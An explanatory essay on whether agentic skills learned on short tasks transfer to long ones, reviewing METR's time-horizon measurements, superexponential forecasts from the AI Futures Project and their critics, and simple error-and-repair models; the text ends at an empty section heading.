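# Do skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, and does this speed up the growth of AI task length?

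## The claim that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do things like run programs, edit files and look things up on the web. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster since 2024 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). In their tests, the best model from 2019 could handle questions that take a person about two seconds. By the spring of 2025, the best model succeeded about half of the time on software tasks that take an expert nearly two hours.

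Cross-length transfer is one explanation for why the doublings of task length might speed up. On this view, agents learn to plan, check their work, recover from errors and use tools while training on short tasks, and these abilities keep working on much longer ones. Each further doubling would then need less new ability than the last.

### How METR measures task length

In the simplest setup that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes a command, and software called a harness or scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model then writes its next command, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

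The 170 tasks in the study run from about a second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the tasks under the same conditions as the agents, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

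Each agent then attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when its input is zero. The fit gives each agent a value of β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a value of h. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon, the human task time at which it has a 50% chance of success.

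In an invented example, two experts finish a debugging task, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times, √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. An agent succeeds on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. With natural logarithms and β equal to 1, the formula fits these results exactly, because the odds of success are then h divided by t, which gives four to one at fifteen minutes, even odds at one hour and one to four at four hours. The agent's 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% time horizon is fifteen minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

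The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time or the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). If the invented agent finishes its one-hour tasks in six minutes, its horizon is still one hour. Running for a month doesn't give an agent a month-long horizon either. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

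Repeating a short task does not make it a long one either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. This distinction matters because the claim that skills carry over would be nearly trivial if long tasks were just collections of short ones.

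The human in the comparison is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

In an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained why METR ranks task difficulty by time. Most benchmarks get harder by requiring rarer expertise. METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein thought might come closer to agency, though he called this speculative. If he is right, the time horizon is a reasonable place to look for the effects of planning and error recovery.

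### Exponential and superexponential growth

The time horizon grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant, for example when it goes from one hour to two in six months and then to four hours in the next six. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after it is 10% quicker, the second takes 5.4 months and the third about 4.9. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upward.

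A single change in the growth rate is different from a continuing one. If horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and every four months afterwards, growth would follow two exponentials, the second steeper than the first. Rein gave this interpretation with low confidence in September 2025, and added that the possible curves are very hard to tell apart with ten or fifteen models to fit.

Measuring AI progress by task length can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were almost no harder for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that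 crossed the easy stretch would seem to accelerate even without transfer. Long tasks matter most for the claim, but METR warns that its task suite gives unreliable figures above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Four skills at ten minutes and at a month

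An engineer new to a payroll program might take ten minutes to fix a bug that makes overtime pay wrong whenever a shift runs past midnight. Rewriting the whole program in another programming language might take the same engineer a month. Each job needs some special knowledge, such as overtime rules. The other skills they need are general agentic skills: planning, self-checking, error recovery and fluent tool use, which help in almost any task with many steps.

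Planning the repair involves little more than deciding the order of the steps: reproduce the fault, find the function that counts the hours, change it, and run it again. To plan the rebuild, the agent has to divide the program into parts, decide which to build first, and revise the plan in the second week, when it finds that the tax module depends on the holiday calendar.

The agent can check the repair by entering one shift from ten at night to six in the morning and comparing the pay with an amount calculated separately. It can check the rebuild by running the old and new programs on several years of past payrolls and comparing every payslip. The principle is the same, but someone has to think of the second comparison and build it.

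Error recovery differs more between the repair and the rebuild. In the repair, the agent's first attempt may break ordinary day shifts, and the agent then has to notice this, undo the change and try another. In the rebuild, a wrong payslip in week three may result from a decision made on day two, such as storing hours in whole minutes when the old program rounded them to quarter-hours. By then, a lot of other code depends on that decision.

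Tool use differs least between the short job and the long one. The agent searches, edits and runs tests a dozen times in the short job and thousands of times in the long one. The long job adds a few tools, such as a file of notes for whatever no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

So short tasks do resemble long ones, as the claim assumes, but only in part. An agent that does ten-minute repairs gets plenty of practice at undoing a bad change, but it never has to trace a fault back through three weeks of its own work.

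There is some evidence that these skills limit real agents. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so only twice. But o1 gave up early or submitted an unchecked answer in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and failed 6 times because of bad plans or badly chosen tools, compared with 4 for GPT-4. These counts are not a clean comparison, because o1 solved more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. Tool use clearly improved across models. GPT-3 struggled to write a command in the required format, GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line per command, and o1-preview edited files without trouble.

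Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. That fits the transfer claim, but we cannot tell from the transcripts whether the newer models learned these skills on short tasks or long ones. All the models also did worse where feedback was unclear or carried a penalty. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function, with a penalty for every probe.

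### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones can mean three things. The weakest version is that practice on short tasks helps somewhat on long ones. A stronger version is that the skills work almost as well on long tasks, so an agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes during a ten-minute repair still catches nine in ten in the fourth week of a rebuild. The strongest version, and the only one that predicts superexponential growth, is that skills carry over so well that each doubling of the time horizon needs less new capability than the one before.

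Evidence for the weakest version of the claim is not evidence for the strongest. If training on ten-minute repairs raises an agent's success on month-long rebuilds from 2% to 6%, skills have carried over, but the next doubling of the horizon may still take as many resources as the last one did, or more.

Even if skills carried over to longer tasks without any loss, this would not show that each doubling of task length takes less effort than the last. For example, an agent might make one fatal mistake per hundred hours of work, at a rate that stays constant however long the task runs. To double the length of the tasks it can complete, its developers must halve that rate, and halving it again may be no easier. To support the strongest version of the claim, someone has to compare the effort that successive doublings take, with other causes of progress held steady, and find that it falls.

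The claim first circulated in this strongest form in April 2025, when the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published its supporting forecasts. In one of these, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take less progress than going from one hour to two, because long-horizon reasoning "easily generalizes from short to long time horizons". They noted that doubling times had recently fallen from about seven months to 3.5, though on few data points, and that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. They were unsure that the human pattern would hold for AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%, and they modelled it as each doubling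 taking 10% less time than the one before. In May, Lifland revised the model so that the probability of superexponential growth starts lower and rises as task lengths increase.

In a companion essay, *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project put more weight on "meta-skills", such as learning new skills and combining old ones. The group argues that because people use these to treat a big project as a set of smaller goals, later doublings should require fewer new skills.

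Others have since narrowed or complicated the claim. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* limits the argument to software-engineering tasks whose results an agent can test easily and automatically while it works. Its author thinks growth in task length is already well into the superexponential range for these tasks, because an agent can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. This claim is more defensible than the general one, given that the agents Kwa and colleagues tested did worse without clear feedback.

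The essay *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* says that AIs that can do weeks of real work might plausibly do years of it with slight modifications. But it also points out that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and that much of this work happens in teams. It is therefore not obvious what a month-long task for a single agent would be. METR (2026) has the same difficulty with its task suite, which is entirely self-contained tasks.

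### Two other reasons to expect acceleration

AI can speed up AI research, which would make horizons double in fewer months even if no skill carried over from short tasks to long ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The investigators thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Lifland and Jurkovic model this effect separately from what they call "inherent" superexponentiality, and anyone looking for signs of transfer in the recent record has to separate it out too.

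The other reason follows from how the time horizon is defined. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI able to match human experts at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. The argument doesn't establish when this faster growth would begin or which skills would cause it. METR considers it a good argument but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing the strength of this effect alone can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

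## Why transfer would make each doubling of task length easier

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued for superexponential growth in March 2025, soon after METR published its time horizon results. He expected each doubling to take about 10% less time than the one before. He noted that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. He also made an argument, based on the skills that AIs lack, about when the speed-up should start and what should cause it.

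### Counting the missing skills

Suppose an agent usually completes tasks below a certain length and usually fails at longer ones. Kokotajlo reasons that the agent must lack some skill that hardly matters in the shorter tasks but often determines success in the longer ones. For example, an agent that can't trace a fault back to an old decision can still do ten-minute payroll repairs, but it will probably fail at a month-long payroll rebuild.

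Kokotajlo then imagines a finite list of every skill that people have and AIs lack. He places each skill on a scale of task length, at the length where it begins to matter. The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of task length covers the same distance. He expects many skills at the short end, a fair number in the middle and few at the long end, with none beyond around a few years. He argues that a one-hour job requires many skills that a six-minute job does not, while working alone for ten days requires few beyond those needed for a one-day job.

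If AIs learn skills at a constant rate, the time a doubling takes depends only on how many skills lie in that stretch of the line:

T = n / r

The doubling time in months is T = n/r, where n is the number of new skills the doubling requires and r is the number AIs learn per month. For example, if AIs learn 20 skills a month, a doubling that requires 100 new skills takes five months. If the next two doublings require 90 and 81, they take 4.5 months and about four months. Kokotajlo conceded that this was a hand-waving argument.

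The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by considering human ability. Good programmers can write both short and long programs, and poor ones write both badly, so human ability doesn't obviously stop at any particular length. METR's formula gives the people in its experiments a time horizon of only about an hour, but the AI Futures Project attributes this to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

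On this account, meta-skills let people take on projects of any length. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook, but he worked on one stage at a time, such as programming the site, raising money or hiring. The group therefore expects an AI to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both steps multiply the length by roughly 100,000.

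If each doubling requires slightly fewer new skills than the last, doublings should speed up gradually. But if an agent needs only a few meta-skills to handle projects of any length, task length could grow at its usual pace until the agent acquires them, then jump.

In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a further reason to think that planning and error correction matter more as tasks get longer. These skills help with many different tasks and at many steps within each task. He thinks that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks mostly means learning many unrelated things, while going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks mostly means getting a little better at planning and correcting errors. He added that he had trouble stating this intuition rigorously.

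### What the conclusion depends on

The argument has three premises: skills carry over to longer tasks with little loss, long tasks require few new skills, and AIs keep learning at a constant rate. Kokotajlo stated the last two. He implied the first by giving each skill a single place on the line, as though an agent that has learned to check its work on ten-minute tasks never has to relearn this for month-long ones.

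In the invented example, growth speeds up less, or not at all, if a premise fails. If transfer is lossy, 40 of the 100 units of learning in every doubling might go on practising old skills at the new length, and only the other 60 would shrink by 10% each time. Doubling times would then fall from five months towards two, so growth would speed up for a while and settle into a faster exponential. If instead the learning rate falls by 10% per doubling, from 20 skills a month to 18, the second doubling requires 90 skills and takes five months, as long as the first. And if long tasks require as many new skills as short ones, growth does not accelerate at all.

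### Work trials and jobs

Among people, success at short tasks is a good guide to success at long ones. Employers often hire someone for years after a one-week work trial, because people who do well for a week tend to do well in the job. Success at short tasks has been a worse guide for AIs, which by 2025 could pass many work trials but could do far fewer of the jobs. AIs also did well on short IQ tests, which correlate with career success in people, but their scores were a poor measure of how useful they were.

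A likely explanation is that a trial tests only a sample of abilities. In people, these usually come with others that the trial doesn't test, such as remembering last month's decisions or noticing that the manager's priorities have changed. An AI can have the tested abilities without the others, especially if its developers trained it on thousands of similar exercises.

More recent estimates also show this difference. Redwood Research puts the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's task suite. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. So the same agents, with the same ability to plan and recover from errors, have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another. That is a gap of five to six doublings, so task length explains only part of where the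 agents fail.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a job differs from a trial in more than length. A job has vaguer goals, more people and slower feedback, and an agent might fail at those even if its planning carries over. Lifland and Jurkovic compared messier and tidier tasks in METR's data. On tasks under an hour, the best success rate on the messier tasks was about 60% in February 2025, a level agents had passed on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On tasks over an hour, the lag was only seven months, but success on the messier tasks was around 10%, which is too low to give much confidence in the comparison.

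This answer preserves low-loss transfer but makes the other premise harder to believe, because agents would still have to learn to handle vague goals and slow feedback. It also affects the timing of the acceleration. The intuition that an agent could string weeks of work together into a year is about weeks in a real job. A week-long test task is more like a work trial, so agents may reach a measured horizon of several months before they can do a real week's work. If the acceleration depends on real weeks, it would start later on METR's graph than the argument seems to suggest.

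### Skills that appear only in long projects

If each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one working month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one working day to two. In a June 2025 critique, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal doubted that later doublings would be faster. In titotal's view, an amateur with tutorials and copied code could manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

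Lifland drew the opposite conclusion from his own programming experience. A four-month project seemed to him to involve much more planning, dividing up of work and error correction than a one-month project, and this difference was bigger than that between a four-hour job and a one-hour job. He infers that general agentic skills matter most at long lengths, so progress in them should bring several doublings quickly. But the same observation could mean that long projects require much better planning, which would make it hard to get from one month to four.

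For their second forecasting method, Lifland and Jurkovic listed the skills that agents would have to add to get from well-specified month-long coding tasks to the work of an engineer at an AI company. The engineer handles codebases of half a million lines, works from a vague description without ready-made tests, and runs several projects that depend on one another. Jurkovic estimated that AIs progressing at the 2024 rate would take three months to learn to work without outside feedback. Lifland estimated six months, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated about 18.

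The FutureSearch forecasters pointed to an engineer's need to weigh the wishes of dozens of people, wishes that are hard to read and change during the project. A ten-minute repair involves nothing like this. Lifland and Jurkovic replied in effect that long coding projects already involve plenty of poor feedback, so an agent that had mastered them would have learned much of what it needs.

Long tasks may also be harder than their measured length suggests, because that length is based only on people who succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many able mathematicians had tried and failed, so calling it a seven-year task understates its difficulty. Filan raised the same problem with Lifland on AXRP, noting that a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour counts as a one-hour task. If most people who try the longest tasks never finish them, the number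 of additional skills needed may not fall at all as tasks get longer. Kokotajlo's tail is plausible for long routine projects, such as the payroll rebuild, but much less plausible for long research projects.

### The cost of practice

A constant learning rate is hard to reconcile with how developers train AIs. The AI Futures Project says most training consists of very short tasks, such as predicting the next piece of text, because these are cheap to run and easy to grade. Long tasks can't be practised as often. An AI in a data centre can't found a company a billion times a day, and a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. People need far fewer examples to learn, which the group attributes partly to abilities they inherit through evolution.

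Suppose that learning a skill takes a fixed number of practice runs, each as long as the task. Every doubling of task length then doubles the computing power needed to learn each skill. If each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last, the total computing power needed rises by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 each time. Developers whose computing power grows exponentially would then complete the doublings at equal intervals rather than ever shorter ones. Those intervals would be about 15% shorter than if every doubling required the same number of new skills, since log 1.8 / log 2 is about 0.85.

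The result changes if agents can learn the skills on short tasks. A practice run then takes the same resources however long the eventual task is, and having fewer skills to learn does make each doubling take fewer resources than the last. So besides keeping old skills working, low-loss transfer could keep the learning rate constant. The exceptions are skills that matter only in long projects, because agents can't practice them on short tasks. There may be few of these skills, but they would take the most resources to learn.

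Forecasters at FutureSearch thought that if AIs needed artificial training data for very large software projects, producing it could be very hard. Lifland and Jurkovic, also forecasters, raised the possibility that each increase in task length would require a lot of training on tasks of the new length.

Long tasks also involve more text. In the standard design of a language model, the computation needed to relate every piece of text to every other grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much of this computation. This is not a hard limit on task length. A person doesn't need ten times the memory for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, because people forget most of the details and keep notes. But an agent has to learn to do the same, or its developers have to change the design.

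Even if every skill were equally hard to learn, the number AIs learn per month would depend on how much their developers spend. Lifland told AXRP that computing power and research staff can't keep growing at their recent pace into the 2030s, while AIs that do research could speed progress up. His group's models therefore measure progress against effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. The group claims that each doubling of task length takes a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last. Whether it also takes fewer months depends on how fast effective compute grows.

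### Skills that come in degrees

Kokotajlo's analysis treats a skill as something an agent either has or lacks, but many skills improve gradually. For example, an agent may catch half of its mistakes, then 60%, then 70%, and eventually more than a person would. Kokotajlo agreed but thought this left his analysis unchanged, presumably because each improvement can be counted as a separate skill.

Each doubling of task length may require just as much improvement as the last, even if it involves fewer new skills. Unless an agent can repair its mistakes, it still has to halve its rate of fatal mistakes each time the task length doubles.

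A different model of long tasks makes the same point without assuming that any skill belongs to long tasks in particular. It treats the length of a task as a rough count of its subtasks, which come from one large pool. The agent can do most of the subtasks in the pool but not all of them. If it lacks a share P of the pool, its chance of completing a task with n subtasks is

(1 − P)ⁿ

If P, the share of subtasks the agent can't do, is 2%, the agent has an even chance of completing a task with about 34 subtasks. At 1% the number rises to about 69, and at 0.5% to about 138. Longer tasks are harder only because they contain more subtasks, any of which the agent might be unable to do. To double its horizon, the agent has to halve P, and no halving is easier than the one before. If developers train their models on exponentially growing amounts of data, and P falls as a power of that amount, the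 horizon grows exponentially. If the data grow more slowly, so does the horizon.

General agentic skills still matter in this model. Better self-checking might cut the missing share from 2% to 1% across the whole pool, which would double the horizon. This would be true whether the horizon was an hour or a month, so the skill does carry over to longer tasks. But the next doubling would require halving the missing share again, from 1% to 0.5%.

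The pool is a simplification too. Long tasks also require agents to order the parts and fit them together, which is where Kokotajlo would look for the skills he thinks agents lack. They may also repeat similar subtasks or offer several routes to the goal, which would make them easier than the formula implies. Both accounts explain why agents fail more often as tasks get longer. If tasks are draws from a pool, agents should fail at long tasks for the same reasons that they sometimes fail at short ones. Kokotajlo's account implies that long tasks should also produce kinds of failure that short tasks rarely reveal, and that these should become fewer as horizons grow.

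### How much difference a 10% reduction makes

Lifland and Jurkovic started their April 2025 forecast from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. To reach one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 668-fold, or about 9.4 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take about 42 months.

If each doubling takes a fraction s of the time of the one before, n doublings take

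T × (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

where T is the length of the first. With T at 4.5 months and s at 0.9, the 9.4 doublings take about 28 months instead of 42. The formula also has a limit. As n grows, sⁿ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches T / (1 − s), which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite only 17 months after it reaches one working month.

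| Reduction per doubling | Months from 15 minutes to 167 hours | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | Never |
| 1% | 40 | 450 |
| 5% | 34 | 90 |
| 8% | 31 | 56 |
| 10% | 28 | 45 |
| 15% | 23 | 30 |

Small differences in the reduction hardly affect the first few doublings, but they change the date of an infinite horizon by years. These figures leave out any help that AIs give to AI research.

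Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. After Lifland's revision in May, growth was superexponential from the start in only 25% of simulations.

### titotal's objections and the reply

titotal objected that the forecast gave little reason for this particular curve, and that its authors had fixed the 10% figure without allowing for any uncertainty about it. The date of the infinite horizon also has a strange property. It depends on the first doubling time and the reduction, but not on the starting horizon. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

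The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They are right if the skill-count argument is correct, because the difficulty of a doubling then depends on task length rather than the date. Their reply defends the curve's consistency but gives no reason to choose 10% over 5%.

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. With only eleven data points, the record could not decide between them. The forecasters agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and said that they relied mainly on the conceptual arguments. They also admitted that their thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published. On reflection,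 they thought they should have given it more than 45%.

Other criticisms led Lifland and Jurkovic to make corrections. They acknowledged a bug that exaggerated how much AIs would speed up research before the arrival of a superhuman coder, which made their median date about nine months too early. A superhuman coder is an AI that outdoes a company's best engineers, much faster and at lower cost. Together with other changes, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. None of these changes bears directly on whether skills carry over.

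### The parameter in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had. Much of the change came because the group expected AIs to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

In the new model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" serves the same purpose as s. If one doubling of the horizon takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, a factor of 0.9 means the next takes about an eightfold increase, which is nine-tenths as large on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower factor gives superexponential growth. Lifland's median at launch was 0.92, which corresponds to the 8% row of the table if effective compute grows steadily.

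In the 2026 interview with AXRP, he put the probability of a factor below 1 at about 90%, double the probability he gave superexponential growth in April 2025. The 90% includes factors like 0.99, which he said would make little practical difference.

The starting doubling time also matters. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of it from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. With a factor of 0.92 and steady growth in effective compute, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the infinite horizon forward from 69 months to 50.

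Lifland told AXRP that he chose the original 0.9 because it seemed reasonable. The 45% was a compromise, because he thought that growth should probably be superexponential but saw little empirical support and knew that others disagreed. For the newer model, he first wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without checking what factor his answers implied, and then chose a value that roughly matched. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth did not depend much on those data.

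Working blind was a sensible precaution against choosing a number to suit a date, but the number still reflected one forecaster's sense of difficulty, and the formula didn't match that sense very well. Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths of weeks to months, while the formula applies the same reduction from the start. When Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and predict an infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland said the dependence on intuition was unavoidable for now.

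These estimates are useful for working out what the argument implies, but they are very weak evidence that it is true. Lifland's probability doubled mainly because he had thought more about the concepts. Since he, Kokotajlo and their colleagues developed the argument together, their agreement adds little evidence.

The AI Futures Project has come to rely less on the parameter. In its August 2026 update, it wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about superexponential growth. It now gives most weight to how much AIs speed up programmers at AI companies. Forecasts from time horizons, from this speed-up and from company revenue gave similar dates for the automation of coding, which the group found somewhat encouraging. It also acknowledged that its members might have unintentionally chosen estimates that confirmed what they already believed.

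Thomas Kwa of METR went further and left the parameter out of his model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), writing that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle its value. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes no superexponential growth in horizons. Its median forecast still has AIs doing more than 99% of AI research and development by the end of 2032. Kwa's model produces very fast progress without assuming that long tasks get easier to learn, so seeing such progress in the next few years would not show that they do.

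## How far error recovery and self-checking can extend task length in theory

The forecasts above depend on assumptions about how hard later doublings will be. A simple model of errors and repairs makes some of those assumptions precise. It builds on the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of METR's results.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals its 50% time horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

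The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts, from about half at 1.5 hours to more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would imply 6%. This may be because people are better at correcting themselves, or because the average mixes people of different ability.

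In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a newer analysis that fits the success rate with exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value for AI agents barely changed as models improved, because failure rates fell by a similar proportion at every point in a task. If better recovery had helped mainly in the later parts of long tasks, k should have fallen too.

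These estimates can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Agents fail most of the hard tasks even at modest lengths, so the successes at greater lengths come mostly from easy tasks, and the average failure rate seems to fall. The same curve can arise even if the failure rate rises during each task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same METR tasks to distinguish these possibilities and found no sign of a falling rate, though that result also depends on untested assumptions.

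### Adding repair

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent makes an error at each step with probability p, and notices and repairs it with probability r. Any unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is

q = p(1 − r)

As in the subtask model above, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, with q in place of P. It is one half when n is about 0.69/q, which is the agent's 50% length. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps, better repair has these effects:

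| Errors repaired | Errors missed | 50% length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 69 |
| 90% | 10% | 693 |
| 95% | 5% | 1,386 |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 2,772 |

The agent makes just as many errors in the last row as in the first, but it can complete tasks 40 times as long. Once the agent catches 90% of its errors, the next doubling of task length takes an improvement of 5 percentage points, the one after that takes 2.5, and the number of points keeps halving. But each doubling still requires the agent to halve the share of errors it misses.

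Whether a doubling needs "less new capability" therefore depends on the scale used to measure capability and on how training changes r. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of its errors and training adds one percentage point a month. The first doubling takes five months, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. After ten months the agent repairs every error and its 50% length is infinite. If training instead halves the share of missed errors every five months, every doubling takes five months. Both agents repair 95% of errors after five months. After seven and a half months, the first repairs 97.5% and the second 96.5%, so the two kinds of growth would be hard to tell apart by measuring recovery alone.

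Halving seems more realistic than a steady gain in points, because an agent learns to catch obvious errors first, so the ones it still misses are probably harder to notice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar calculation for single-step accuracy, assuming no self-correction, to show that task length can keep doubling at a steady pace while accuracy rises by less and less. This is a good reason not to infer a slowdown from shrinking gains on short tests, but it supports exponential rather than superexponential growth.

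In the formula, making fewer errors lengthens tasks just as repairing them does. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can also double its 50% length by making half as many errors. But an agent may start with almost no ability to repair errors. Going from repairing 0% to 90% would make its 50% length ten times longer, or a little over three doublings, and if this happened quickly it would look like acceleration. Afterwards, the 50% length would go back to doubling each time training halved the errors left after repair.

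### Errors that no review can repair

If the agent reviews its work repeatedly, and each review catches 90% of the remaining errors, the task length it can complete 50% of the time rises from 693 steps with one review to 6,931 with two and about 69,300 with three. This is the intuition behind Redwood Research's argument that enough error recovery allows an unlimited time horizon.

Some errors, however, are irreversible, and the agent cannot detect others. If these two kinds together make up 1% of all errors, the 50% length is 636 steps with one review, 3,483 with two and 6,307 with three. The second review increases this length more than fivefold, while all the reviews after the third add only a tenth in total. More reviews cannot raise the length past about 6,900 steps, even if the agent repairs every other error, so developers have to make irreparable errors rarer to go further.

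Voting among several copies of a model has a similar limit. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. Their system asked for each move separately and kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability a and competes with a single wrong one, the wrong one wins with probability

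1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))ᵏ)

When a is 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 50% length of about 670,000 steps. A lead of four raises it to about 67 million. These large gains from a little extra checking require the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one on one step in 10,000, more votes make that answer more certain to win, and the 50% length is again limited to about 6,900 steps. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because Meyerson and colleagues could specify the steps in advance.

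### Why longer tasks may contain more irreparable errors

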